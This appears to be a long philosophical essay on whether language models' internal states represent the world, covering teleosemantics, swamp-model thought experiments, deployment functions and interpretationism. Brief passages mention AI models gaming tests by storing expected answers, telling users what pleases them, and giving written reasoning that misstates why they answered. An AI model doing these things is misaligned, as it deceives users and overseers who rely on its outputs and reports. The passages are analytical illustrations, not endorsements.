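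A more serious difficulty is that it's unclear which hidden causes a model would track. A program generated Othello-GPT's synthetic games by following the rules, so nobody's beliefs about the board affected the moves. But when someone writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the immediate cause is a mistaken belief. To predict what this person will write next, a model needs to track the belief more than the fact. The facts may still help it predict what well-informed writers will say. The argument from efficiency therefore gives us reason to expect a model to track both, but no way to determine which one a particular state tracks.

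Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* reaches a more modest conclusion by applying a theory like Millikan's to one algorithm in detail. An earlier talk of the same title, announced by Umeå University, began with Word2vec. Mallory argues that word embeddings describe facts about the contexts in which words appear, and that they also have a directive side, somewhat like a beaver's tail splash, which both warns other beavers of danger and gets them to dive.

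In Millikan's theory of bee dances, a honeybee's dance shows other bees where nectar is, and changes in the dance's length and direction correspond to changes in the nectar's distance and direction. Mallory argues that changes from one word vector to another likewise correspond to changes in what the vectors represent. If the vectors represent contexts, moving from the vector for "dog" to the vector for "cat" corresponds to moving from the contexts of "dog" to those of "cat".

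This is a plausible account of Word2vec, since the rest of that small network uses the vectors only to predict neighbouring words. The ICML paper also holds that activations and features in pre-trained language models represent co-occurrence statistics. That is harder to establish, because a language model can connect the same fact with many different wordings, often in several languages. Dretske's idea about new routes helps here, since a state that responds appropriately to new descriptions of a fact isn't tied to a fixed list of word patterns. But the state could still represent a more abstract pattern in the text rather than the fact itself.

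Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model can acquire temporary functions while it reads a prompt. For example, researchers have given models a few colour words with their RGB codes (the amounts of red, green and blue in each colour) and asked for the code of another colour. A correct answer depends on the colour, and some evidence suggests that transformers can do a kind of learning from such examples without changing their weights. But producing an activation that suits the current prompt is different from keeping a state because it worked before, so this is a weaker case of selection than the other two.

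### Borrowed contact with the world

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, accepts that training involves real selection but objects that the model gets its connection with the world from human judges. A frog with a faulty detector goes hungry, so the animal whose states have content also suffers when those states are wrong. In preference tuning, the model has the states but the judge interacts with the world, and the model receives only a number that rates a piece of text.

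This shows how different the two cases are, but the source of a reward seems to matter less than Cojocariu thinks. A handler who knows where some drugs are hidden can train a dog to find them. The drugs are no use to the dog, and the handler decides which searches count as successful. Yet the dog may well develop a state that represents the drugs, or at least their smell.

Cojocariu's other objection is that language models lack the direct contact that the dog has when it smells the drugs. A fly controls the frog's visual state from moment to moment, and the state stops when the fly leaves. Fires have influenced a model's weights through what people wrote about them, which Cojocariu calls "causal ancestry", but no fire is affecting the model now, so there is no "causal coupling".

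Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. They gradually change how they use words like "heavy" and "outside" to suit their new surroundings, but the model still recommends stepping outside for fresh air. Cojocariu compares the model to a map of Earth taken to Mars. But a map of Earth still represents Earth on Mars, so the comparison shows that the model's states are out of date or that the settlers are using them in the wrong place, not that the states are about nothing in the world.

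In a later Brains Blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that people also rely on indirect links, learning about quarks and ancient cities through instruments, books and other people. They acknowledge that language models differ substantially from animals in depending entirely on such links. Someone who reads about an ancient city has already seen walls and streets, and that experience may be part of why the reading is informative.

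Cojocariu thinks some such experience is essential. On this view, a history of encounters connects a cat to the mouse it tracks, and the cat needs no state that represents the mouse. Words can later build on such connections, but a model trained on text has none. If this is right, teleosemantics gives the wrong explanation of the cat as well as the model. The objection therefore depends on a broader dispute about whether animals without language have representations.

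### Images and bodies

Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a model's states can refer without images or a body, because training on text alone can sometimes supply both a causal link to the world and a suitable function. They also conclude that neither images nor a body is enough for reference, since adding a camera or a robot may leave the functions of the model's states unchanged.

Coelho Mollo and Millière use the example of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. Training moves the vectors for an image and its own caption closer together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. They doubt that this gives CLIP's states functions involving the world, because success depends only on matching images with text. But this is hard to reconcile with their argument that pre-training a model to predict text can select for states that track hidden causes. It's unclear why matching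 images with captions couldn't do so too, since tracking whether a dog is present is an efficient way to match photographs of dogs with captions about dogs.

Their case against relying on a body is stronger. SayCan is a robot system in which a language model breaks instructions down into simple actions. If someone says they have spilled a drink, it might plan to find a sponge, pick it up and take it to the spill. Its designers didn't train the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so the robot makes the model more useful without giving the model's internal states any new functions.

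Developers built other systems, such as RT-2 and OpenVLA, by taking models already trained on text and images and training them further to control robots. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this further training can give internal states functions that depend on physical success, such as tracking the features of an object that matter for picking it up.

Images may also help by giving a system several routes to the same thing. The system might read about a dog, see a photograph of it and watch it through a camera. On Dretske's proposal, the ability to keep learning new routes is evidence that a state represents the dog rather than one of the cues for it. Images aren't strictly necessary on this view, but they make it harder to explain a state as tracking only patterns in text.

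### When a computer checks the answer

Developers also train models on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing programs, which it runs on test cases, or proofs, which it checks step by step. This weakens the case for saying that post-trained states represent human beliefs, because a program that returns the wrong total fails the test even if every programmer who looks at it thinks it is correct.

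Human beliefs can still affect what training rewards through the tests. A programmer who wrongly thinks 1900 was a leap year might write a test that requires a program to accept 29 February 1900. Training would then reward the mistake. A model might also pass the tests without solving the problem, for example by writing a program that just stores the expected answers. So a state could have the function of tracking what makes a program correct, or only what makes it pass. This is the same problem as in the frog example, and better tests would reduce the difference between the two without removing it. In either case, success depends on what happens when the program runs, which is a fact about something other than the text or anyone's opinion of it.

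Proof checkers leave less room for this kind of mistake, because they apply the same rules to every step. Training with them could plausibly give a state the function of tracking whether one statement follows from another, which could help explain the content of logical relations. But it can't by itself make a state refer to particular objects, such as Paris, because a valid proof stays valid if we reinterpret its names in the way that turned "Paris" into a name for Lyon.

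Actions are more promising for reference, because their success can depend on particular things. Coelho Mollo and Millière explore this possibility in their Brains Blog post, using models such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, which learn from combinations of images, language, the position of the robot's body and sequences of movements. They argue that training keeps at least some of these models' states because they help the system choose actions that change the world in a certain way.

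The strength of this case depends on what the training measures. Training a robot only to copy recorded movements rewards agreement with the recordings, just as preference tuning rewards agreement with judges. If the reward instead depends on whether the cup ends up in the cupboard, a state that tracks the cup's position helps because of where the cup is. A faulty sensor could still give the wrong reward, but the robot's success doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs about the cup.

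For agents that search the web or operate software, Coelho Mollo and Millière mention several candidates for what has the content: the underlying model, a planning component and the whole cycle of using tools over time. Suppose Poland has moved its capital to Kraków and an agent looks up the news before answering. The agent could say "Kraków" on the day of the move, while the same underlying model without a search would still say "Warsaw". If training had rewarded the agent for checking current facts, the function of tracking Poland's capital might belong to the cycle of searching and answering rather than to any state inside the model.

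## Is content fixed by a system's history or by how it is used now?

If training gives a state its function, two systems that work identically today can differ in what their states are about. Philosophers have argued over an extreme case of this since 1987, when Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, a creature that by chance matches Davidson atom for atom but has no history. In the usual telling, lightning striking a swamp produces it. Swampman would talk just as Davidson did, but evolution didn't select any of its parts and it has never learned anything. On an etiological theory, its parts therefore have no functions and its brain states represent nothing. Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, calls Swampman by far the scariest threat to theories that ground content in history.

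### Swamp models

Coelho Mollo and Millière describe two machine versions of the case. In one, "Swamp LLM", the random starting weights of an untrained model happen to match those of a trained one. They accept that this model's states refer to nothing. Nothing in the world has influenced its weights, and training has not selected any of its states for what they do, so there is no objective basis for calling some of its outputs successes and others failures. If it prints "Canberra is the capital of Australia", the sentence is no more about Canberra than one that ants happened to trace in the sand.

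In "Lucky Pre-Training", a model goes through only pre-training but by coincidence ends up with exactly the same weights as a model that has also had preference tuning. The first model has a history, so some of its states can represent the world if pre-training alone can give them the right functions. But if a state in the tuned model refers to something only because of preference tuning, the matching state in the first model refers to nothing, even though both states play the same role in the model's processing.

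It is hard to accept that identical programs could differ in content. Suppose a company stores the trained model and the accidental one on the same drive and loses the labels. The files match bit for bit, so the models give the same answers, and every probe or intervention has the same effect on both. No test could show which file has states about Canberra. Hundertmark lists two standing complaints about history-based content that apply here: nobody can discover the content without knowing the history, and the content seems to have no causal or explanatory power of its own.

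A difference in history can be real even when it can't be observed. A perfect forgery of a banknote differs from a genuine note only in where it came from. But researchers attribute content to a model's states partly to explain what the model does, and here a difference in content explains no difference in behaviour.

Coelho Mollo and Millière add that even brief fine-tuning would start to give the accidental model's states functions. But suppose the fine-tuning requires no corrections and leaves every weight unchanged. The model's states would then come to represent the world even though the model itself had not changed. A defender can reply that natural selection often preserves a trait instead of altering it, and that preservation is enough for a function. This reply is consistent, but it makes the puzzle about the two files more vivid.

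Abram Demski's blog post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* relays a different defence from the philosopher David Papineau. Papineau compares teleosemantics to the theory that water is H₂O. Such a theory has to fit the actual world, and a story about some other chemical that behaves like water doesn't refute it. The machine cases are certainly remote from the actual world. SmartCredit, the mortgage program, is tiny by current standards, with about 150,000 weights. If each weight were a 16-bit number that a computer picked evenly at random, the chance of matching one particular set would be

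(2⁻¹⁶)¹⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 2⁻²⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰,

which is less than one in 10⁷²²⁰⁰⁰.

Papineau's defence works best for animals, whose history of selection nobody disputes. It is less secure for machines, because training may not be the right kind of history. In a talk summarised in the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology's ESPP 2026 Book of Abstracts, Coelho Mollo says it is unclear whether training a neural network counts as genuine learning, or at least as the kind of learning that can give states representational functions. If it doesn't, an ordinary trained model has no better claim to content than the accidental one.

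### Looking only at present structure

Demski distinguishes two meanings of the claim that a state "has been optimized" to reflect the world. On the historical reading, some process such as evolution or training did the optimising. On the structural reading, the state only has to look optimised, meaning that we can predict a lot about it by assuming it serves a purpose. On that second reading, Swampman has thoughts, and we would treat the two files alike.

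According to Demski, the structural reading counts too much as meaningful. Somewhere in the universe, drifting gas may for an instant form the shape "1+1=2". This seems to be a true statement on the structural reading, though it means nothing on the historical one. A commenter on the post replies that nothing in the gas produces the pattern for something else to use, whereas Swampman has a visual system that produces states and a motor system that acts on them. The accidental model passes this test too, since its later layers use what its earlier layers compute. The commenter concedes, however, that without a history it may be unclear which of several possible uses a state is for, which is the same problem that history was supposed to solve in the frog's case.

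### Functions from deployment

Iwan Williams proposes a different source of functions in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a talk at the same 2026 ESPP meeting. AI systems are artefacts that people build and use for their own purposes, so those purposes may help fix what the systems' states represent. He calls the resulting functions deployment functions and defines them at two levels.

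- An AI system has the deployment function of doing *X* if agents design, deploy or use it to do *X*.
- A component has the deployment function of doing *F* if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing *F*.

A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions therefore has the function of answering them, even if its only training was to predict the next token. If one of its internal states helps by carrying information about which city is a country's capital, then carrying that information is the state's function, and the state represents which city is the capital. The lost labels no longer matter, because both files get the same contents when people use them for the same task. Samuel Wheeler used designers' intentions to explain how a chatbot's sentences can be true or false, and Williams extends a similar idea to states that no designer has examined.

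That extension is controversial. Williams cites a 2024 paper by C. Hurshman, *Do opaque algorithms have functions?*, which argues that the parts of an opaque neural network can't get functions from anyone's intentions. A clock's designers know what each gear is for, but nobody writes a neural network's internal workings by hand, and its engineers don't have the necessary beliefs about what its components do.

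Williams answers with the example of Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of such structures, but Williams contends that the minerals still had the function of forming them, because that is how they contributed to what the Romans wanted from the concrete. Likewise, a component of a system that engineers built for a purpose can have a function even if the engineers have no beliefs about that component.

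The example shows that people can make something without knowing how a part of it works, but it doesn't clearly favour deployment over history. If the Romans kept using a recipe because their harbour walls lasted, then the minerals are there partly because of what they do, and an etiological theory gives them the same function. A better test would be something people use that has no such history. Suppose a hiker picks up a stone to hold a door open, and the stone is heavy enough because it contains iron ore. The stone now has the function of holding the door open. It is less obvious that the ore has one too, and Hurshman could say that it only has an effect that happens to be useful.

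### What a function has to do

Williams thinks a theory of functions for AI should meet three requirements: normativity, misrepresentation and explanatory relevance. Normativity means that a component with a function is supposed to do something and malfunctions if it doesn't. Robert Cummins's account, on which a part's function is roughly its contribution to some capacity of the whole, is weaker on normativity because we can simply assign a different role to a part that stops making its usual contribution. Deployment functions provide a standard because people intend the whole system to behave in a certain way, and a component that keeps it from doing so has malfunctioned.

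They also allow for misrepresentation, since a state can fail to carry the information it is supposed to carry. Etiological functions meet both requirements as well.

Williams therefore argues for preferring deployment functions because they are more relevant to what researchers want to explain. Interpretability researchers usually want to predict a system's failures, correct them and build systems that serve people better. They judge success by the tasks people now use the system for, which may differ from what training rewarded. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) supports part of this view. It holds that researchers have to break a network into components and understand what each contributes to assess whether the network fulfils its function. They can do that without knowing how the components came about.

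This describes much interpretability work well, but a system's history can also explain its failures. Suppose a service for answering factual questions often gives popular misconceptions as answers. These answers are failures relative to its deployment function. But if human judges rewarded the model for saying what they already believed, its states may be doing what training selected them to do, and an engineer who wants to fix the service needs to know that. Training functions are often better than deployment functions for explaining why a fault exists, even though deployment functions are better for determining what counts as one.

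### Can there be functions without history?

Under Williams's definition, a component has a function if it *contributes* to what the system is for. A failing component isn't contributing, so we have to ask under what conditions it would contribute. Hundertmark argues that this question creates a dilemma for attempts to base content on biological functions without appealing to history.

Hundertmark criticizes theories by Timothy Schroeder and Bence Nanay. Schroeder holds that functions come from regulation, as when the body regulates its temperature. On his theory, a brain state represents prey only if the system that produces it is disposed to change it when it doesn't match whether prey is present. Nanay holds that a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. Both theories require parts of the brain to be disposed to behave in certain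 ways, and whether they would behave in those ways depends on the body and the surroundings.

If content depends on a system's actual body and surroundings, it disappears too easily. A blindfolded person's visual system can't correct its states to match the scene, so on Schroeder's theory those states would have no content. Yet people can have visual hallucinations in complete darkness. On Nanay's theory, an animal would lose the representations that guide its actions if it lived in a sheltered enclosure where nothing it did affected its fitness.

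The alternative is to ask what would happen under standard conditions. A sugar cube in cling film is still soluble, because it would dissolve in water if nothing were covering it. Similarly, the blindfolded person's visual system would correct its states if it were in a healthy body with enough light. But Hundertmark argues that what counts as standard for a visual system depends on how it is designed to work, and that in biology design comes from selection, so this approach still relies on history. Hundertmark extends the argument to a theory by Mark Bauer that uses Cummins's account of functions, and challenges anyone who disagrees to explain standard conditions without history.

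A similar choice arises for deployment functions. Suppose a software fault garbles every answer from the fact-answering service before it reaches a user, so that none of the model's states helps answer anyone's question. If content depended on actual conditions, the state for Australia's capital would lose its content until someone repaired the fault, which is no more plausible than the result about the blindfold. Williams can instead appeal to the conditions in which the company intends the service to run. Schroeder and Nanay can't give this answer, because nobody has intentions about how a frog's brain should run.

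So deployment functions can probably escape the dilemma. They depend on some history, since someone has to have adopted the system for a purpose, but not on the training history, which is what Williams wants to do without. They can't explain content in general, though, because the company's intentions already have content, and that content must come from somewhere else.

### One model, two services

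Differences between training and use are common, unlike Swampman, which can seem too far-fetched to matter, and a single model can serve two companies at once. Suppose that preference tuning rewarded a model only for accurate answers, and that one of its internal states determines which city it names as the capital of Australia. One company uses the model to answer factual questions. Another uses the same weights to write fiction, and a customer asks for a thriller set in an Australia whose capital is Sydney. On some occasion in each service, the state indicates Sydney and the model writes "Sydney".

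| | Fact-answering service | Fiction service |
|---|---|---|
| Training history, with tuning for accuracy | Represents the actual capital, falsely | Represents the actual capital, falsely |
| Training history, if the model had learned only to predict text and this gave its states no functions beyond text | Represents a pattern in text | Represents a pattern in text |
| Deployment | Represents the actual capital, falsely | Represents the capital in the story, correctly |

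The history-based verdict on the fiction service is awkward, because the state did what the customer needed and an engineer who "corrected" it to Canberra would spoil the thriller. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that real post-training usually includes requests for stories as well as for facts. The state might then have the more complicated function of tracking whichever capital the request concerns, and the two theories would agree. They disagree only where people use a model for something that its training didn't reward.

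The deployment theory also faces an awkward case when the deployer and the user have different purposes. Suppose a novelist asks the fiction service what the real capital of Australia is, and the state again indicates Sydney. The company deployed the system to write stories, but the novelist is using it to check a fact. Williams's definition mentions designers, deployers and users but doesn't specify whose purpose takes priority when they conflict. He could say that the state has two functions and two contents, or that the use on a particular occasion takes priority, in which case a state's content can change from one request to the next, even when the same copy of the model handles both.

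Content that changes with the user in this way is derived, since the state has it only because people use the system for a certain purpose. But the meaning of a figure in a paper ledger is derived in a different way, because a bookkeeper decides what each figure stands for. The novelist decides only what the system is for, and what the state contributes to that purpose is a matter of fact that everyone involved might get wrong, as the Romans would have if asked why their concrete lasted.

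Content from training has a better claim to be original. People's aims help produce it, because engineers choose what to reward, but once training has given a state its function, the state keeps that function even if nobody goes on using or interpreting the model. A sceptic such as Searle could therefore accept everything Williams says about deployment and still deny that the model has any content of its own. To answer that sceptic, a defender of machine content needs to appeal to the training history or to some other source of content that doesn't depend on the machine's users.

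## Does content depend on the best interpretation of the whole system?

Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever beliefs and desires make the best sense of its behaviour, and that its words mean whatever best fits those attitudes. Nobody can therefore settle what one word or state means without considering the rest. The philosophers Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett developed the approach, but they disagreed about what evidence an interpreter may use and what makes one interpretation better than another.

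### Interpreting Karl

Sita's remark about the bat in the window is false if she means the animal and true if she means the sports equipment. To choose between these readings, an interpreter needs to know what she believes, but much of the evidence for her beliefs is what she says. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson concluded that an interpreter has to work out beliefs and meanings together, using only evidence available to someone who doesn't understand the language. He called this radical interpretation.

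Lewis (1974) imagined that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including his history and what would cause what in him, and that we have to work out what he believes, what he desires and what his sentences mean. Lewis's principles for doing this include the following.

- Charity: Karl believes and desires what we would in his place, given his life history of evidence.
- Rationalisation: Karl's behaviour serves his desires, given his beliefs.
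- Truthfulness: Karl's sentences have meanings on which he counts as truthful in his language.

Chalmers (2025) explains in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that Davidson allowed the interpreter only facts about behaviour, and that Dennett's "intentional stance" continued that tradition. Lewis also allowed physical facts about what goes on inside the head of Karl, the person being interpreted. Nobody could collect all those facts about a person, but researchers can know almost everything about a chatbot's computations, so Lewis's problem is close to a practical one for machines.

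### Two interpretations of "Canberra"

Rationalisation by itself leaves far too many solutions. Suppose a chatbot always gives the answer *a* with the highest expected utility,

*EU*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*s*) *U*(*a*, *s*).

Here *P*(*s*) is the probability the chatbot assigns to the world being in state *s*, and *U*(*a*, *s*) is how much it values giving answer *a* in that state. A user asks for the capital of Australia, and the chatbot answers "Canberra". On one interpretation, it is 90% confident that the capital is Canberra and 10% confident that it is Sydney, and it values a true answer at 1 and a false one at 0. The expected utility is then 0.9 for "Canberra" and 0.1 for "Sydney".

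On a second interpretation, the chatbot is 90% confident that the capital is Sydney. We can cancel out this change by also changing its desires:

*U*′(*a*, *s*) = *U*(*a*, *s*) *P*(*s*) / *P*′(*s*).

A true answer is now worth 9 if the capital is Canberra and about 0.11 if it is Sydney. The expected utilities are 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 and 0.9 × 0.11 ≈ 0.1, as before. On this interpretation, the chatbot thinks the capital is probably Sydney but cares 81 times as much about being right if it is Canberra. Both interpretations predict the same choice among any set of answers, and they still do after new evidence, as long as the chatbot updates its probabilities in the same standard way on both.

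Charity excludes the second interpretation, because we wouldn't have those beliefs and desires in the chatbot's place. Other rivals are harder to exclude. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, points out that people converse for reasons. For example, they ask a question because they want to know something and think the hearer may know it. A chatbot could answer "Canberra" because it wants to tell the truth or because it wants to please the user, and wanting to please isn't bizarre.

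### Truth or knowledge?

Davidson's version of charity favours interpretations on which a speaker's beliefs are mostly true. Timothy Williamson objects that this would favour interpreting Stone Age people as agreeing with many truths of quantum mechanics, if their language happened to have a suitable structure. He proposes instead, in *Philosophical 'intuitions' and scepticism about judgement* (2004), that reference maximises knowledge.

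In Williamson's example, Emanuel sees a woman called Celia and imagines a detailed character and life history for her from her face. None of it is true of Celia, but by coincidence all of it is true of Elsie, whom he has never seen or heard of. Emanuel's word "she" refers to Elsie if the best interpretation is the one that gives him the most true beliefs, but to Celia if it is the one that gives him the most knowledge. This is because he knows that Celia is standing in front of him and knows nothing about Elsie.

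A chatbot can be in much the same position. Suppose a user tells it only that Celia is a dentist in Leeds, and it invents a birthplace, a university and a career for her that all happen to fit Elsie. Maximising truth could make the chatbot's "Celia" refer to Elsie. Maximising knowledge gives the better answer, that the name refers to Celia, because the chatbot could know only what the user told it about her.

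*Interpretive Charity and Content Externalism* argues that neither principle fits well with externalism. Luke, for example, read in an article that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. If Luke's "Peano" referred to Gödel, his belief would be true. Whether it would also be knowledge depends on whether the article is a good source about Gödel, which is hard to judge without deciding whom the article's "Peano" refers to. Maximising knowledge therefore makes causes and sources relevant to choosing an interpretation, but it may not replace an account of how names pass from one speaker to another.

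### Does a chatbot respond to its evidence?

In *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, Stoljar and Zhang (2024) argue that ChatGPT doesn't think because thinkers are by nature rational. If ChatGPT did think, they reason, it would be an irrational thinker, because it doesn't respond correctly to its evidence.

Whether a model responds badly to its evidence depends on what that evidence is. It could be the model's training text, the current conversation or, for an agent, also the results of its searches and tests. If Poland moved its capital, a model that still answered "Warsaw" might be responding quite well to its training text. But if a user had just shown it the news, the same answer would be a failure to respond to evidence.

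The philosopher Grace Helton makes a related argument that a system has beliefs only if it can change them in response to strong counter-evidence. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein reply that models can learn within a conversation even though their weights stay fixed. They cite a 2021 study by Xie and colleagues in which GPT-2 learned from examples in its prompt much as an ideal statistical reasoner would.

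Stoljar and Zhang cannot require perfect rationality either, since people also ignore evidence. Chalmers suggests that a system that keeps giving the same wrong answer has a false belief, whereas one whose answer changes with the wording of the question may have no stable belief on that subject. An irrational chatbot could therefore lack beliefs on some subjects and still have them on others.

Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, also reject the argument. They suggest that if language models think at all, they probably think only by association, not rationally. Interpretationists would find this hard to accept, because they hold that states get their content when ascribing it makes rational sense of a system. Purely associative thoughts would need to get their content from something else, such as their causes or the model's training history.

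### Do chatbots have stable goals?

Goldstein and Levinstein think there is a good case that language models have internal representations, but a less certain one that they have beliefs and desires. They find evidence that models' states carry information about the world, affect outputs, support reasoning, share structure with what they represent and result from a selective process. Some of this is too optimistic, given how much word statistics can explain, but interpretationism doesn't depend on it. Interpretationists require a system to have dispositions to act in ways that promote goals, and Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence for these inconclusive.

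Goldstein and Levinstein argue that producing mostly text does not leave a chatbot with too few actions to have beliefs and desires, since a person whose whole life took place in text could still have them. They also describe experiments in which Mei and colleagues (2024) had chatbots play the Ultimatum Game. In this game, one player proposes how to split some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. GPT-3 tended to offer more if it had previously played the responder. GPT-4, as responder, tended to ask for less if it had previously been the proposer. These results show some sensitivity to the other player's position, but making a single offer requires very little planning.

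Coding agents provide much better evidence. They divide a task into steps, edit several files, run tests and change the plan when something fails. As Goldstein and Levinstein note, they often write out a plan and then follow it. When an agent reads an error message, edits the right file and runs the test again, the natural explanation is that it wants the program to work and believes the fault was in that file. On an interpretationist view, it is now hard to deny that the best agents have fairly stable goals within a task.

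*AI Wellbeing* (2025) also argues from a functionalist theory it associates with Lewis, on which beliefs and desires are whatever states fit our common-sense assumptions about them. Some language agents keep written records of their beliefs and plans, and their designers intend these records to work in line with those assumptions. The theory therefore implies fairly directly that such agents can have beliefs and desires.

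Goldstein and Levinstein raise several complications: users set the agents' goals, agents often start each session with no memory of the last, and their behaviour reflects a mix of training and instructions with no clear hierarchy. The first seems the least serious, since an employee who takes on a project because a manager asked still wants to finish it. As for memory, a system may still have had beliefs before it forgot them, and some agents now keep notes between sessions.

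Instability is more worrying, since slightly rewording a request can change what a model does. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each session might produce a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another doesn't care about the game. Alternatively, the model might have the same goal in every session, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it doesn't believe. The second suggestion makes interpretation harder, because the more readily we explain inconsistent answers as lies, the less we can learn from any answer about what the model believes.

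### The network, the conversation and the character

In work with Harvey Lederman, Goldstein also defends an interpretationist account of what chatbots want. In a comment on a post by pauldfr, he explains that they assign beliefs and desires to individual agents, roughly one per conversation. They therefore don't need to find a single set of desires that belongs to the whole model.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to virtual entities, each tied to the memory of a conversation. He calls them quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has these if we can interpret its behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires, whether or not it really has them. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot, would then quasi-desire to know more about its users. Congdon thinks we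 eventually have to decide which quasi-beliefs are actual beliefs.

Interpretationists can avoid attributing desires to every system that seems to have them. ELIZA turned users' remarks into questions by following simple rules, and a desire to learn about its users explains little that the rules don't. If a system has only the desires that belong to the best explanation of its behaviour, ELIZA probably had none. A coding agent is different because its goal explains how it responds to many obstacles that nobody wrote specific rules for.

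We can also interpret the character a chatbot plays. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to play Ned, who believes that the Earth is flat. If we interpret the character, we ascribe that belief to Ned. If we interpret the agent in the conversation, we may conclude that it believes the Earth is round and wants to play Ned convincingly. If the chatbot would answer "round" were the user to stop the game and ask, that supports the second interpretation, even if the user never asks. The network as a whole can produce so many conflicting characters that no single set of beliefs fits it well.

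*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) is more sceptical that anything plays the character in this way. An actor called Roberta might play a Ruthless Queen, but the paper denies that a language model is a single mind behind its characters. It argues that if language models lack a unified psychology, it is simpler to think of a mindless network producing a character with a mind. It also considers a suggestion from Birch that the character is best understood as a simulation in the user's mind. Ned's beliefs would then depend on the user, as a fictional character's beliefs depend on readers and writers.

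Even after choosing a system to interpret, we may need to look beyond it. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) conceded that he had stated his problem too individualistically, because facts about others of the same kind as Karl, the person being interpreted, also matter. A chatbot's kind might consist of other conversations with the same network, other language models or even human speakers of its language. Each choice could support a different interpretation of the same reply.

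### Looking for beliefs inside the model

Internal evidence might distinguish a chatbot that wants to tell the truth from one that wants to please. Chalmers uses the term "propositional interpretability" for the project of finding out what a system believes, wants or supposes from its internal workings. He argues that knowing which concepts are active is not enough, because a system in which *kill* and *humans* are active could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Identifying a complete proposition isn't enough either, because the system could have it as a goal, a belief or merely a supposition.

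Chalmers proposes building a "thought logging" system that would keep a running record of another system's attitudes. In a chess game, the log might show a goal of winning, 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then a goal of making that move.

Existing methods for locating and editing facts in a language model are only partly successful. In causal tracing, researchers disrupt the activations for the words "The Eiffel Tower" and then restore the original activations at different points to see which ones bring back the answer "Paris". Researchers have also edited a middle layer of a model so that it put the tower in Rome and advised people to fly there to see it. But the edit changed only some of the behaviour that goes with a belief. When the researchers asked the edited model about a tower in Rome, it didn't name the Eiffel Tower.

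Feng and colleagues (2024) combined several probes to decode whole propositions. One probe identifies names, another identifies countries, and a third matches names to countries, so the combined output can be a proposition such as "Greg lives in Italy". Chalmers points out that probes apply to belief-like states and don't obviously extend to goals. Goals are what we most need to know about when a chatbot might just be trying to please. A model's written chain of reasoning may mention its goals, but it is often an inaccurate account of why the model gave an answer.

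*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that researchers have to start from behaviour. This seems right to the extent that a state counts as a desire rather than a belief largely because of how it affects what a system does. But researchers can use other evidence too. Suppose two interpretations predict the same answers, but only one attributes to the model a desire to please the user. If experiments show that the model computes what the user would like to hear before it chooses an answer, we have a reason to prefer that interpretation.

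### Kim's argument

An interpretation could also aim to maximise the knowledge of someone other than the system being interpreted. Cappelen and Dever, as part of their wider programme for adapting theories of meaning to machines, propose that the right interpretation of an AI system's outputs maximises what its users know. Kim argues in *ChatGPT Does Not Mean Anything, Yet* that, on this proposal, current outputs have no meaning, using GPT-4 as the main example.

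1. The right interpretation of an AI system's outputs maximises its users' knowledge.
2. A belief is knowledge only if it is safe, meaning that the person could not easily have formed a false belief on a similar basis.
3. GPT-4 is unreliable in situations that its users don't know about.
4. Even when GPT-4 gives a correct answer, a user could therefore easily have formed a false belief by relying on it, and so doesn't gain knowledge.
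5. Since users gain no knowledge by giving meaning to the outputs, the outputs mean nothing.

For the third step, Kim cites a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues in which GPT-4 often gave up correct statements when challenged with absurd arguments. In another 2023 study, Arkoudas found that GPT-4 could state a mathematical theory correctly and then fail to apply it to simple questions.

The fourth step does not hold in general. Kim's argument works only where failures are close to the case in question, as they may be when a student relies on GPT-4 to apply a theory. Someone can still learn the temperature of a warm room from a thermometer that fails below −30 °C, even if they don't know about the fault. Similarly, a user who asks for the capital of Australia and doesn't argue with the answer may be in no danger of forming a false belief, although GPT-4 would have changed its answer in response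 to an absurd challenge.

The last step needs another premise. If no interpretation gives users any knowledge, maximising knowledge gives no reason to prefer the ordinary English reading to any other, including the one on which the outputs mean nothing.

Kim limits the conclusion to current systems and calls for more openness about how reliable models are. Many outputs now come with independent checks, such as a program's test results or a computer-verified proof, so users can safely rely on them. But it would be odd if "Canberra is the capital of Australia" meant nothing until someone published a study of the model's failures. Such a study could change whether we should trust the sentence, but we would already have to understand it to decide that. This gives us more reason to doubt Cappelen and Dever's principle than to conclude that GPT-4's sentences were meaningless.

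### Does content need an interpreter?

A long-standing objection to interpretationism is that it makes content depend on an interpreter. The content of a chatbot's beliefs would then be derived, like the meaning of a number in a ledger. The interpreter's own thoughts would also need an interpreter, and so on without end.

Interpretationists usually reply that nobody has to do any interpreting. Lewis asks which attitudes the facts about Karl determine, and he uses the interpreter to make that question vivid. Goldstein compares beliefs with tectonic plates, which exist if and only if they are part of the best theory of geology. Plates belong to that theory because they help explain the geological data, and they would exist even if there were no geologists. Goldstein and Lederman call their view "objective interpretationism". On this kind of view, as Lederman and Mahowald also explain, a system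 can have beliefs without being conscious or having internal representations that match those beliefs.

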